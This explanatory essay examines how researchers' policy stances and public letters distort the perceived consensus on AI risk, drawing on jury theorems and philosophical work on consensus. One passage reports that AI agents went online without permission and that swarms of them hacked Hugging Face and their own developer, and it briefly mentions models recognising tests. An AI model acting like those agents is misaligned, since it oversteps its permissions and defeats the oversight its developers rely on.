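# How researchers' policy positions affect the perceived consensus on technical questions

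## What experts judge, what they recommend and what the public thinks they agree on

Perceived consensus is what an observer believes, correctly or not, about how far the experts on a question agree. It matters because most people cannot check a technical claim themselves. Someone without training in climate physics or machine learning will usually ask what the specialists think, and agreement among specialists is, under the right conditions, evidence about the answer. But outsiders rarely see researchers' technical judgements directly. They see open letters, testimony, interviews and newspaper profiles, much of which is about what governments or companies should do. They infer from these recommendations what the researchers believe, and then how many researchers believe it. That inference can fail in any field where research bears on policy. The dispute over the risks of artificial intelligence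 (AI) is an early and well-documented example.

### Believers and sceptics in 2015

In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex. He was replying to a run of press articles claiming that real AI researchers, unlike Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, did not worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human. Popular Science had written that people who build working systems "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". The articles kept citing the same few people, chiefly Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Alexander listed prominent researchers who had publicly expressed concern about superintelligence, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a textbook used in some 1,200 universities, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

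Alexander then worried that his list would wrongly suggest a field split into "believers" and "skeptics". The sceptics he read kept making two points: human-level AI was a long way off with no obvious path to it, and anyone demanding bans on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. On timing, he cited a 2014 survey in which AI researchers, on average, expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and leading believer who had co-run the survey, expected it significantly later. On what to do, both sceptics and believers wanted a few bright people to start on the preliminary problems while everyone else refrained from panic and bans.

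LeCun, whom Alexander called probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that people should design precautions and set up ethics panels even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who also appeared regularly in the sceptical articles, thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some time and effort.

"Get a few people working on it" is a vague recommendation, so it is easy to agree on. Alexander conceded that serious differences remained over how quickly to act, which he traced mostly to whether AI might improve so suddenly that the preparation would have to be finished beforehand. Russell wrote of possibly "species-ending" problems, while LeCun thought the whole matter remote. People who backed the same modest research programme therefore held quite different views of the danger. A reader who saw only their recommendations would have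 overestimated how much they agreed about the risk, while one who relied on the headlines would have missed their agreement about what to do.

### Judgement, position and consensus

The 2015 episode involves several things that ordinary talk about "what experts think" runs together.

A *technical judgement* is a researcher's belief about a matter of fact or probability. For example, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. LeCun puts the chance at effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares the two estimates to show how wide the range is.

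A *policy position* is a view about what should be done, such as LeCun's support for ethics panels. It depends on technical judgement, but also on values, costs and what the person expects the measure to achieve.

*Expert consensus* is agreement among most of the relevant experts, though not necessarily all, on a stated claim. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most experts expect AI to continue to improve. That consensus does not extend to how likely AI systems are to escape human control, on which experts' views vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

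Finally, *perceived consensus* is what the public thinks experts agree on. For example, a reader of Popular Science in 2015 might have concluded that AI researchers as a group were unworried.

A *dissenter* is an expert who rejects or declines to endorse the majority's technical judgement. Opposing a policy does not make an expert a dissenter. Two researchers may share every technical belief, including that loss of control is quite likely, while one campaigns for a pause in AI development and the other opposes it because they think it would only let less careful developers take the lead.

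Slogans make it harder to separate experts' judgments from their recommendations. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that their statement "AI is normal technology" is a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Someone who hears only the phrase cannot tell whether the speaker is making a forecast or a recommendation.

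Experts' policy positions and technical judgements tend to be correlated, which is why people infer one from the other. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, and asked separately about their technical beliefs and about when, if ever, anyone should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale. Those who thought no one should ever build AGI averaged 1.8. We can't tell from this correlation which view came first, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

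His figures are also a reason not to read too much into the pattern. Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views. Someone who heard only one answer from such a person would probably guess the other one wrong.

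### What the AI dispute is about

The report by Bengio and colleagues is a convenient guide to the technical questions because it recommends no specific policies. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Three of the open technical questions come up repeatedly in the public debate.

One uncertainty is how fast AI capabilities will grow. The authors think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

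Another is how likely *loss of control* is, by which they mean a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and no one has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents went onto the internet without permission and did things nobody had approved. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's case, swarms of agents together hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. A break-in that people can detect and stop does not meet the definition of loss of control, but it involves the kind of autonomy that worries those who think loss of control is likely.

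Researchers also disagree about whether current safety methods are adequate. Bengio and colleagues find that it has become harder to get harmful output from AI models through deliberate attacks, but users can still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave afterwards, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

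The policy options form a separate list:

- **A pause or a ban.** An open letter of March 2023 called for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In September 2026, NPR reports, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause until scientists establish safety rules, together with a permanent ban on superintelligence.
- **Mandatory testing and reporting.** *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a California law, Senate Bill 53, under which developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents, loss of control among them. It also describes a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have the US Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.
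- **Voluntary commitments.** In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
- **No new rules.** The investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks belong to a group that, in NPR's account, wants AI research free of regulation because rules could slow innovation or let China overtake the United States.

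No answer to a technical question is enough on its own to settle which option on this list to choose. The list is also longer than it was in 2015, when Alexander could write that nobody serious on either side wanted to stop AI research. Eleven years later, a US senator wants to stop it, at least temporarily, and NPR reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown. Much of today's disagreement over policy is real.

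### From a private judgement to a public impression

Between what a researcher believes and what the public takes researchers to believe there are five steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. **A researcher forms a judgement.** He may be judging outside his own specialty, or letting a preferred policy colour his reading of the evidence. In Field's sample 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Much of the argument about loss of control rests on it.
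2. **The researcher takes a public position, or keeps quiet.** Either choice can misrepresent the judgement behind it. Russell, in a passage that Alexander quotes, said that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately thinking that the field should take the issue very seriously.
3. **Someone attaches a label.** A label is a group name, such as "doomer" or "accelerationist", that assigns a researcher to a camp, and it can credit him with beliefs he does not hold. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, an AFP story from September 2026, puts Amodei among the doomers; NPR, in the same month, put him with the effective altruists, a movement concerned with humanity's long-term welfare. AFP made do with two camps and a cautious middle, where NPR needed at least six groups.
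4. **Someone counts the researcher, or leaves him out.** The choice of whom to count can settle the result in advance. Alexander admitted to his list only people who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity" (runaway self-improvement by machines), and he presented it as a counterweight to one-sided lists of sceptics. Within days Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, recommended it on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as a comprehensive review of prominent researchers' opinions.
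5. **An observer infers a level of agreement.** He may take a headline for the state of a field. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni once surveyed his colleagues and published the result as "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The reply was MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither headline includes a percentage, and people who read only one of them would have come away with opposite impressions.

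Some of these failures make a divided group look united. The pause letter of 2023, which warned of digital minds that no one can reliably control, gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. A signature was poor evidence of any particular technical judgement, though it was natural to read it as an endorsement of the text. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of the early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with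 almost every line". The study was a course paper without peer review, and its small sample leans towards people at MIT, so it cannot establish what share of all signatories thought as Vardi did.

People can also make the opposite error and mistake agreement for division. Alexander thought he saw this in 2015, and there is a more recent example. *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. NPR places Kokotajlo among the "safetyists" and treats the "normal technology" view of Narayanan and Kapoor as a separate faction. Yet in July 2025 members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint essay that followed in Asterisk, lists their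 shared views. Both teams think that AI with the full range of top human abilities will probably not arrive before 2029. They agree that no one has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably act on human values, and that AI must not control critical systems for now. They also want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the systems, and governments to build their own technical expertise.

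They disagree mostly about the longer run, where their forecasts differ widely. Kokotajlo's median date for such an AI was 2030, and his two co-authors gave 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

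## What expert agreement is worth as evidence

The harm done by miscounting the experts on each side depends on how much an observer could have learned from a correct count. The oldest tool for working this out is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It covers groups voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether a defendant is guilty. It applies equally well to researchers who accept or reject a claim about the world.

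### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet assumed that all members of a group have the same chance p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that the members are independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, one expert is right 60% of the time, a majority of three 65%, a majority of eleven 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. In a small group, the share of experts who are right can easily fall below half by chance, but as the group grows, that share settles near 60%, which is a majority.

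The theorem describes how often majorities are right in general. But someone who reads about a particular split among experts knows the vote and needs to work out how likely the claim is to be true. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, calculates this with Bayes's theorem and the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false.

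Suppose that k out of n experts accept the claim. If the claim is true, those k are right and the other n − k are wrong. The probability of such a split is

C(n,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If the claim is false, the k who accept it are the ones who are wrong, and the probability is

C(n,k) × (1 − p)ᵏ × pⁿ⁻ᵏ

Dividing the one by the other cancels C(n,k) and leaves the likelihood ratio:

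(p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

The exponent 2k − n is the margin, the number of experts who accept the claim minus the number who reject it. The observer starts with his prior odds in favour of the claim, multiplies them by p/(1 − p) for each expert who accepts it, and divides them by the same amount for each who rejects it.

The formula uses the margin between the two sides, not the percentage who agree. List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously for guilt with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. The margins are 12 and 14, so the narrow vote in the large jury is the better evidence. Most people will find this hard to believe, and they are partly right. If every juror had p = 0.6, about 600 of the 1,000 would vote correctly, and a 507 to 493 split would be very unlikely whether or not the defendant was guilty. Such a split would therefore be a reason to doubt that p is 0.6 or that the jurors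 voted independently.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on p. By List's calculations, an observer who starts out undecided and wants to be 99% sure needs a margin of 3 votes if p is 0.9, 12 if p is 0.6, and 115 if p is 0.51. If p is exactly 0.5, the ratio is 1 whatever the vote, so the observer learns nothing from the experts. If p is below 0.5, agreement counts against the claim. With p = 0.4, for example, a vote of 8 to 2 in favour is evidence of about 11 to 1 that the claim is false. Experts are unlikely to be that unreliable across their whole subject, but they can be on a particular question where the available evidence is misleading.

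Experts can also be better at recognising one answer than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* has the example of a climate panel that must judge whether the temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. The panel will probably be right if the correct answer is no, but it can easily miss a yes because the evidence may fit neighbouring values about as well.

List shows that the margin alone doesn't determine the strength of the evidence in such cases. Suppose that experts hesitate to endorse warnings, doing so 55% of the time when a danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 5.5, while each refusal only halves them. A 5 to 5 split, which would be worthless as evidence if only the margin mattered, multiplies the odds by about 157. Interpreting a count of experts correctly therefore requires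 some knowledge of what makes them speak up.

### Miscounting ten experts

Suppose ten independent experts, each with p = 0.6, consider whether a certain kind of AI system could escape human control. Then p/(1 − p) is 1.5.

Suppose six experts think something is possible and four think it isn't. If each opinion is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the margin of 2 gives a combined ratio of 1.5², or 2.25, so an observer who began undecided should now be 69% confident that it is possible. Then an editor decides that three of the four dissenters are not real experts and leaves them out. The public sees a 6 to 1 split, a margin of 5. The combined ratio now appears to be 7.6, and the observer becomes 88% confident.

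If eight of the ten experts think the system could escape, the ratio is 1.5⁶, or 11.4, which justifies 92% confidence. But suppose three of the eight oppose a pause in AI development, and a journalist mistakenly counts them as doubting the danger. The public then sees a 5-to-5 split, which has a ratio of 1 and so provides no evidence either way, even though no expert has changed their mind about the facts.

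| Error | True split | True ratio | Visible split | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out three dissenters | 6 to 4 | 2.25 | 6 to 1 | 7.6 |
| Counting three who agree as dissenters | 8 to 2 | 11.4 | 5 to 5 | 1 |

Counting an expert on the wrong side distorts the evidence more than leaving him out, because it shifts the margin between the two sides by two instead of one. Both errors grow as the experts become more reliable. If each expert has a 0.8 probability of being right, leaving out three dissenters inflates the likelihood ratio 64 times, and counting three who agree as dissenters shrinks it by a factor of about 4,000.

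A count of expert opinion improves when it leaves out people who do no better than chance on the question, since each of them contributes a factor of 1. Who qualifies as an expert on AI risk is hard to settle, but the same standard has to apply to both sides. An editor who checks only the dissenters' credentials will exaggerate the agreement, even if he is right about every person he removes.

### Experts who share evidence or follow one another

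These calculations assumed independence, which real experts rarely have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even researchers who never speak to each other can lack independence, because their judgements have common causes. They have read the same data and learned the same concepts and methods. Data that mislead one of them will probably mislead the others too.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two experts, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. When n experts are independent, the variance of their average judgement (a measure of its random error) is 1/n of the variance of a single judgement. When their errors are correlated, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because each expert shares some error with the n − 1 others. To find how many independent experts would do equally well, set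 this equal to 1/m and solve for m:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 100 experts carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more barely helps, since 1,000 experts are worth 9.9 and no number of them is worth more than ten. The same correlation reduces the ten experts in the example above to about five. If the margin shrinks in proportion, the 8 to 2 split is worth roughly 3.6 instead of 11.4. The formula treats every pair of experts alike, but real fields have schools and cliques, and nobody can work out r from a list of signatures. These limits make the formula more useful as a warning about long lists than as a way of scoring them.

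Later work on the jury theorem supports the same conclusion. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, challenged the independence assumption with a model of jurors who all see the same facts. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) called independence "notoriously violated" and replaced Condorcet's result with the more modest one that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. A majority of any size can be no more reliable than the evidence its members share. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, even a million experts will be wrong in one case out of ten, and knowing which side they took gives a likelihood ratio of about 9.

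Experts may also copy one another. If a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement is worth no more than the guru's own opinion. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) used this case to argue against automatically trusting the larger number of experts. On his account, another expert's agreement adds weight only to the extent that the expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru in either case, so his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no weight.

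Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, and later Jennifer Lackey replied that the number of experts who agree can still be evidence when they depend on one another. One reason is that few researchers follow others blindly. They choose whom to rely on, and may stop if that person's results no longer make sense. Suppose a researcher goes along with a trusted colleague 95% of the time when the colleague is right and 70% of the time when he is wrong. His agreement then multiplies the odds that the colleague is right by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so it is still evidence, though weaker than the 1.5 from an independent expert. Goldman's rule allows for this, since he counts someone who reflects critically on what he has heard as partly independent. It is still disputed how much of the agreement in a given field comes from people who would have noticed a mistake.

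In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller thinks independence is the wrong thing to ask for. Experts who criticise each other's arguments often reach a better conclusion than any of them would have alone, and large groups can divide up the work. Miller notes in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* that some claims rest on more evidence than any individual can review, so the people who accept them have to trust each other's results.

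Discussion therefore weakens agreement as evidence by making experts' judgements more alike, but it usually also makes each expert more competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can also spread misleading evidence or set off a cascade in which people copy each other's opinions. The gain in competence can easily outweigh the loss of independence. If discussion among the ten experts raised p from 0.6 to 0.75 and the correlation from 0 to 0.1, an 8 to 2 split would be worth more than 20, compared with 11.4 before they talked. If it raised the correlation without making anyone more competent, the same split would be worth less than before.

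### When agreement rests on knowledge

An outsider can't measure p or r, so Miller proposes looking at how the agreement came about. He argues that agreement is evidence for a claim when the best explanation of it is that the experts know the claim to be true. That means ruling out luck, a shared bias, evidence that misleads all the experts, and agreement reached for some purpose other than getting the answer right, such as protecting their status or promoting a policy. Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when a consensus meets three conditions.

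**Social calibration** means that the experts are agreeing about the same thing, by the same standards of evidence. According to one study Miller cites, the consensus document from the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo left terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so delegates could act as if they agreed without agreeing. Miller doesn't require experts to share every belief. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics and agree on what it predicts. The people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development agreed on a request, but their reasons ranged from misinformation to extinction, so their signatures don't represent a calibrated judgement of the danger.

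**Apparent consilience of evidence** means that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. When toxicologists studying animals and epidemiologists studying human populations both find that a chemical causes cancer, a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain the result. Miller requires only apparent convergence because scientists have several respectable ways of combining evidence, which can give different answers for the same studies.

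Miller added this condition because a large and varied group of experts can still agree on something false. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker had argued that a consensus probably reflects knowledge if the group is uncoerced, large, and so varied that no shared interest or bias could explain its agreement. Miller answers with the history of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused them. Several unrelated influences happened to favour this wrong answer, though no single bias ran through the whole field. A prominent scientist had published a paper in 1954 that seemed to refute the rival theory, that bacteria were to blame. Physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive in. Drug companies earned more from patients who took patented antacids indefinitely than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.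 In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for their work.

**Social diversity** means that the people who agree differ in background, interests and funding. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. It rests on several kinds of seemingly sound studies, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded all of them. The evidence still appears to converge, but the funding explains this at least as well as the claim being true would.

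The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees with Miller about diversity. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga thinks diversity is useful mainly because varied groups tend to consider more of the evidence. He also thinks rigorous methods of assessment could keep individual judgement in check without diversity, and that too much diversity might make that harder. The tobacco case supports Miller's view, at least for outsiders. Rigorous assessment of the published studies won't help if the sponsor decided which studies there would be, but a layperson can find out who paid for them.

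Miller treats all three conditions as matters of degree. A consensus that fails them may still be correct, and the experts' individual reasons may still be good, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe them. An outsider can easily find out whether the researchers are all from one country or all work for one industry. But judging whether several lines of evidence converge, or whether two researchers mean the same thing by "loss of control", requires some of the expertise that the outsider was relying on the consensus to replace.

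### Why some dissent can be a good sign

The presence of a few dissenters may be a valuable sign that experts reached their views independently, because laypeople can recognize it without technical knowledge. Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that a consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence for a theory than complete agreement. His main example is a study in which 97.1% of the climate science abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. People who deny this warming point to the remaining 2.9%. Dellsén thinks this remainder should make laypeople more confident in the warming than complete agreement would, all else being equal.

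His argument depends on the hypothesis that once a majority of experts came to accept the theory, virtually all the others adopted it without regard to the evidence. He calls this "Groupthink". If 51 of 100 experts accept a theory on its merits and the other 49 then fall in line, the public sees 100 to 0, although the only judgements based on evidence are those of the first 51 and whatever the others thought before they gave in. Groupthink should produce unanimity, so a lasting minority makes it less likely that the majority was merely following. Psychological experiments give the idea some support, since people conform most strongly to a unanimous majority and much less once anyone dissents. Scientists have conformed too, as when several French physicists in the early twentieth century reported seeing "N-rays", a form of radiation that does not exist, after their eminent colleague René Blondlot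 claimed to have discovered it.

Even a slight chance of pressure can make a unanimous vote among ten experts weaker evidence than a 9 to 1 vote. If the experts are independent and each has a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, all ten will endorse a true claim about six times in a thousand and a false one about once in ten thousand, a likelihood ratio of 58. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that pressure would make all ten endorse the claim whether or not it was true. Because independent experts so rarely all agree, most unanimous votes would then come from pressure, and the ratio drops to 1.6. A 9 to 1 vote, which this kind of pressure cannot produce, still has a ratio of 26.

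*When consensus acquits* formally models a similar situation, in which a panel of judges may be compromised and, if it is, will agree regardless of guilt. Unanimity makes it more likely that the panel is compromised, so it is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. Ordinary copying, as in a cascade, is less damaging. Early opinions determine what everyone else says, but they were a response to the facts, so the final agreement still depends partly on the facts.

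Dellsén limits his claim to theories that scientists could reasonably be wrong about. For example, hearing a geographer deny that the Earth is round should not make anyone more confident that it is.

### Fields where dissent is costly

Soviet biologists who did not support Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation risked being sent to the Gulag. That threat explains biologists' agreement with the theory at least as well as its truth would, so Dellsén's argument and Miller's conditions both correctly imply that the agreement was worth almost nothing as evidence. But Miller's diversity condition has to be applied to what people stand to lose, because Soviet biologists could have differed in age, sex, region and training while all facing the same punishment. An observer at the time would have done better to ask biologists in other countries.

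A consensus can still have value as evidence when scientists are penalised for dissent. A few scientists, most famously the biologist Peter Duesberg, deny that HIV causes AIDS. Miller says the scientific mainstream has suppressed and marginalised them. The mainstream is nevertheless right, and drugs that attack the virus keep patients alive. Penalties for dissent make the number of scientists who agree weaker evidence, but they do not affect the laboratory and clinical evidence.

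Dellsén's argument becomes less reliable in fields that penalize dissent, because penalties rarely silence everybody. Suppose that the ten experts privately split 6 to 4, and that three of the four dissenters publicly endorse the majority view to protect their careers. The fourth may speak out only because he has tenure. The public sees a 9 to 1 split, which looks like agreement with the healthy minority Dellsén has in mind. It seems to provide a likelihood ratio of 26, but the ratio for the private split is only 2.25.

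The effect of a dissent also depends on how the pressure works. The earlier calculation assumed that pressure either swayed the whole group or had no effect. Suppose instead that it acts on each expert separately, so that each endorses a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 70% of the time. Ten endorsements out of ten then give a likelihood ratio of 21 in favor of the claim. If one expert refuses, his refusal counts 6 to 1 against the claim, because experts refuse to endorse a false claim 30% of the time and a true one only 5% of the time. The other nine endorsements give a ratio of 15.6, so the combined ratio falls to 2.6. In this case unanimity is far better evidence than a consensus with one dissenter, the reverse of Dellsén's conclusion. This assumes that the dissenter is responding to the evidence. If he would have objected anyway, out of stubbornness or because an audience outside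 the field rewards him for it, his refusal is not evidence either way. A lone dissenter can therefore strengthen the case for a theory, greatly weaken it or leave it unchanged, and a layperson who knows only how many experts agree can't tell which.

Experts sometimes hide their disagreements. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report by leading geneticists on the biological effects of atomic radiation. It presented a common view and concealed major disagreements among them about how much radiation was safe. Miller takes the case from John Beatty, who found two motives. The geneticists feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if they did not present a united front, and they believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. A reader who applied Miller's conditions to the published report would have found little wrong with it,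 because it left out these disagreements.

When readers treat any disagreement as a reason for doubt, they give experts a motive to hide it. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* argues that demanding unanimity, or near unanimity, harms both scientists' deliberations and the openness on which their public authority depends. On this view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, which improves when it includes a minority that the others cannot dismiss. If the group had published its range of estimates for safe exposure, readers could have seen which conclusions all of the geneticists shared.

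## What a policy position reveals about a technical judgement

How much an observer can infer about researchers' technical judgements from their signatures or recommendations depends on how researchers form policy views from their beliefs about a danger.

### How one belief leads to opposite positions

Suppose a researcher is considering a measure against some possible harm, such as mandatory testing of new AI systems. Let p be the probability of the harm without the measure, L the size of the loss if the harm occurs, r the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and C the cost of the measure in the same units as L. On a simple model, the researcher supports the measure when

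p × L × r > C

The left-hand side is the expected loss that the measure prevents. Only p is a judgement about how likely the harm is. The value of r is also a factual matter, but it depends largely on whether companies would comply and other countries would follow. L and C depend partly on values, such as how much weight someone gives future generations or the medical advances that a delay would postpone.

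Take three researchers who all set L at 1,000. (They are A, B and D, because C is the cost.)

| Researcher | p | r | C | Expected benefit | Position | Supports the measure if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 | Supports | 2% |
| B | 5% | 2% | 2 | 1 | Opposes | 10% |
| D | 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 1 | Supports | 0.5% |

A and B think the harm is equally likely, and both think it five times as likely as D does. B is the only one who opposes the measure, and he does so only because he expects it to remove 2% of the risk, while A expects 10%. A and D would sign the same letter supporting it, despite their different estimates of the danger.

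The last column comes from rearranging the rule to p > C/(L × r). Even an observer who knew a researcher's L, r and C would learn only a limit on p from the position, such as that A's estimate is above 2% or that B's is below 10%. Observers usually know none of the three. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the 2023 pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. Koppel was extremely worried, but by his own rule he would have taken the same position at any estimate of 1% or more.

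Opposition to a pause can be even less informative about how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is. A researcher may expect a pause to add to the risk by handing the lead to less careful developers. He would then oppose it however dangerous he thought AI was, and the more dangerous he thought it was, the more strongly he should oppose the pause.

Most measures also affect several harms, so the left-hand side is a sum with one term for each harm. Someone might think human extinction is impossible but still see an 80% chance of social damage of size 50. If he thinks a measure would cut that risk by a tenth, its expected benefit is 4, which is enough to justify a cost of 2. He would then sign alongside A, even though he shares none of A's fear.

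Researchers don't decide this mechanically, and some reject state control of research on principle, whatever the costs and benefits. The model also assumes that a researcher estimates p before choosing a policy, but a preferred policy can influence the estimate.

### Reasoning back from a signature

An observer can use Bayes's theorem to calculate how much a policy position still reveals about a technical judgement. Suppose half the researchers in a field are worried about some danger, and that 60% of the worried and 30% of the unworried would sign a letter about it. A worried researcher is then twice as likely to sign as an unworried one, so a signature raises the chance that the signer is worried from 50% to 67%. A missing signature lowers the chance to 36%, because 40% of the worried and 70% of the unworried would not sign.

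The chance that a signatory is worried depends as much on how common worry is in the field as on the signature. If only a fifth of the field is worried, the same signature raises that chance from 20% to 33%, so the signatory is still more likely to be unworried.

The figure of 36% applies only to someone who saw the letter and decided against signing it. Suppose the organisers reached just one researcher in ten, so that 6% of the worried and 3% of the unworried sign. A signature is as informative as before, but its absence lowers the chance that a researcher is worried from 50% to only 49%, because nearly everyone's name is missing whatever they believe. Treating everyone who has not signed as having refused therefore overstates what a missing signature shows. Even someone who did refuse may, like B, accept the danger but reject the remedy. Others refuse because of their employer or a sentence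 they dislike, and some never sign anything. These are reasons for caution about the studies that have used signatures to sort climate scientists into camps.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reproduces an early tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories by the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. These figures don't show that the other 96% were unconcerned. If half of all employees were worried, including every signatory, an employee who did not sign would still have a 48% chance of being worried.

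The differences between the companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, which probably made it easier for his staff to sign. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees, and Zvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

### What signatories of the pause letter believed

The percentages in the calculation above are invented. To find out what a signature means in a particular case, someone has to ask the people who signed, as Struckman and Kupiec did in the weeks after the pause letter of March 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses. To get more replies, they also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, where Struckman and Kupiec were students. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company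 heads. One of the 37 contributors, the former Microsoft vice-president Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed the letter.

Few of the signatories had signed in the hope of getting a pause, but many liked the idea. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit".

Some signatories did not support the letter's request for a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but he signed because the prominent names on the letter gave it a chance of public impact. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed had expected a pause, and he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Both men were considering the letter's effects, and they could see it as useful even if the pause was a bad idea or never happened. A signature is therefore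 uncertain evidence even of a policy position, so an observer who uses signatures to learn about p may also misjudge what policy the signatories support.

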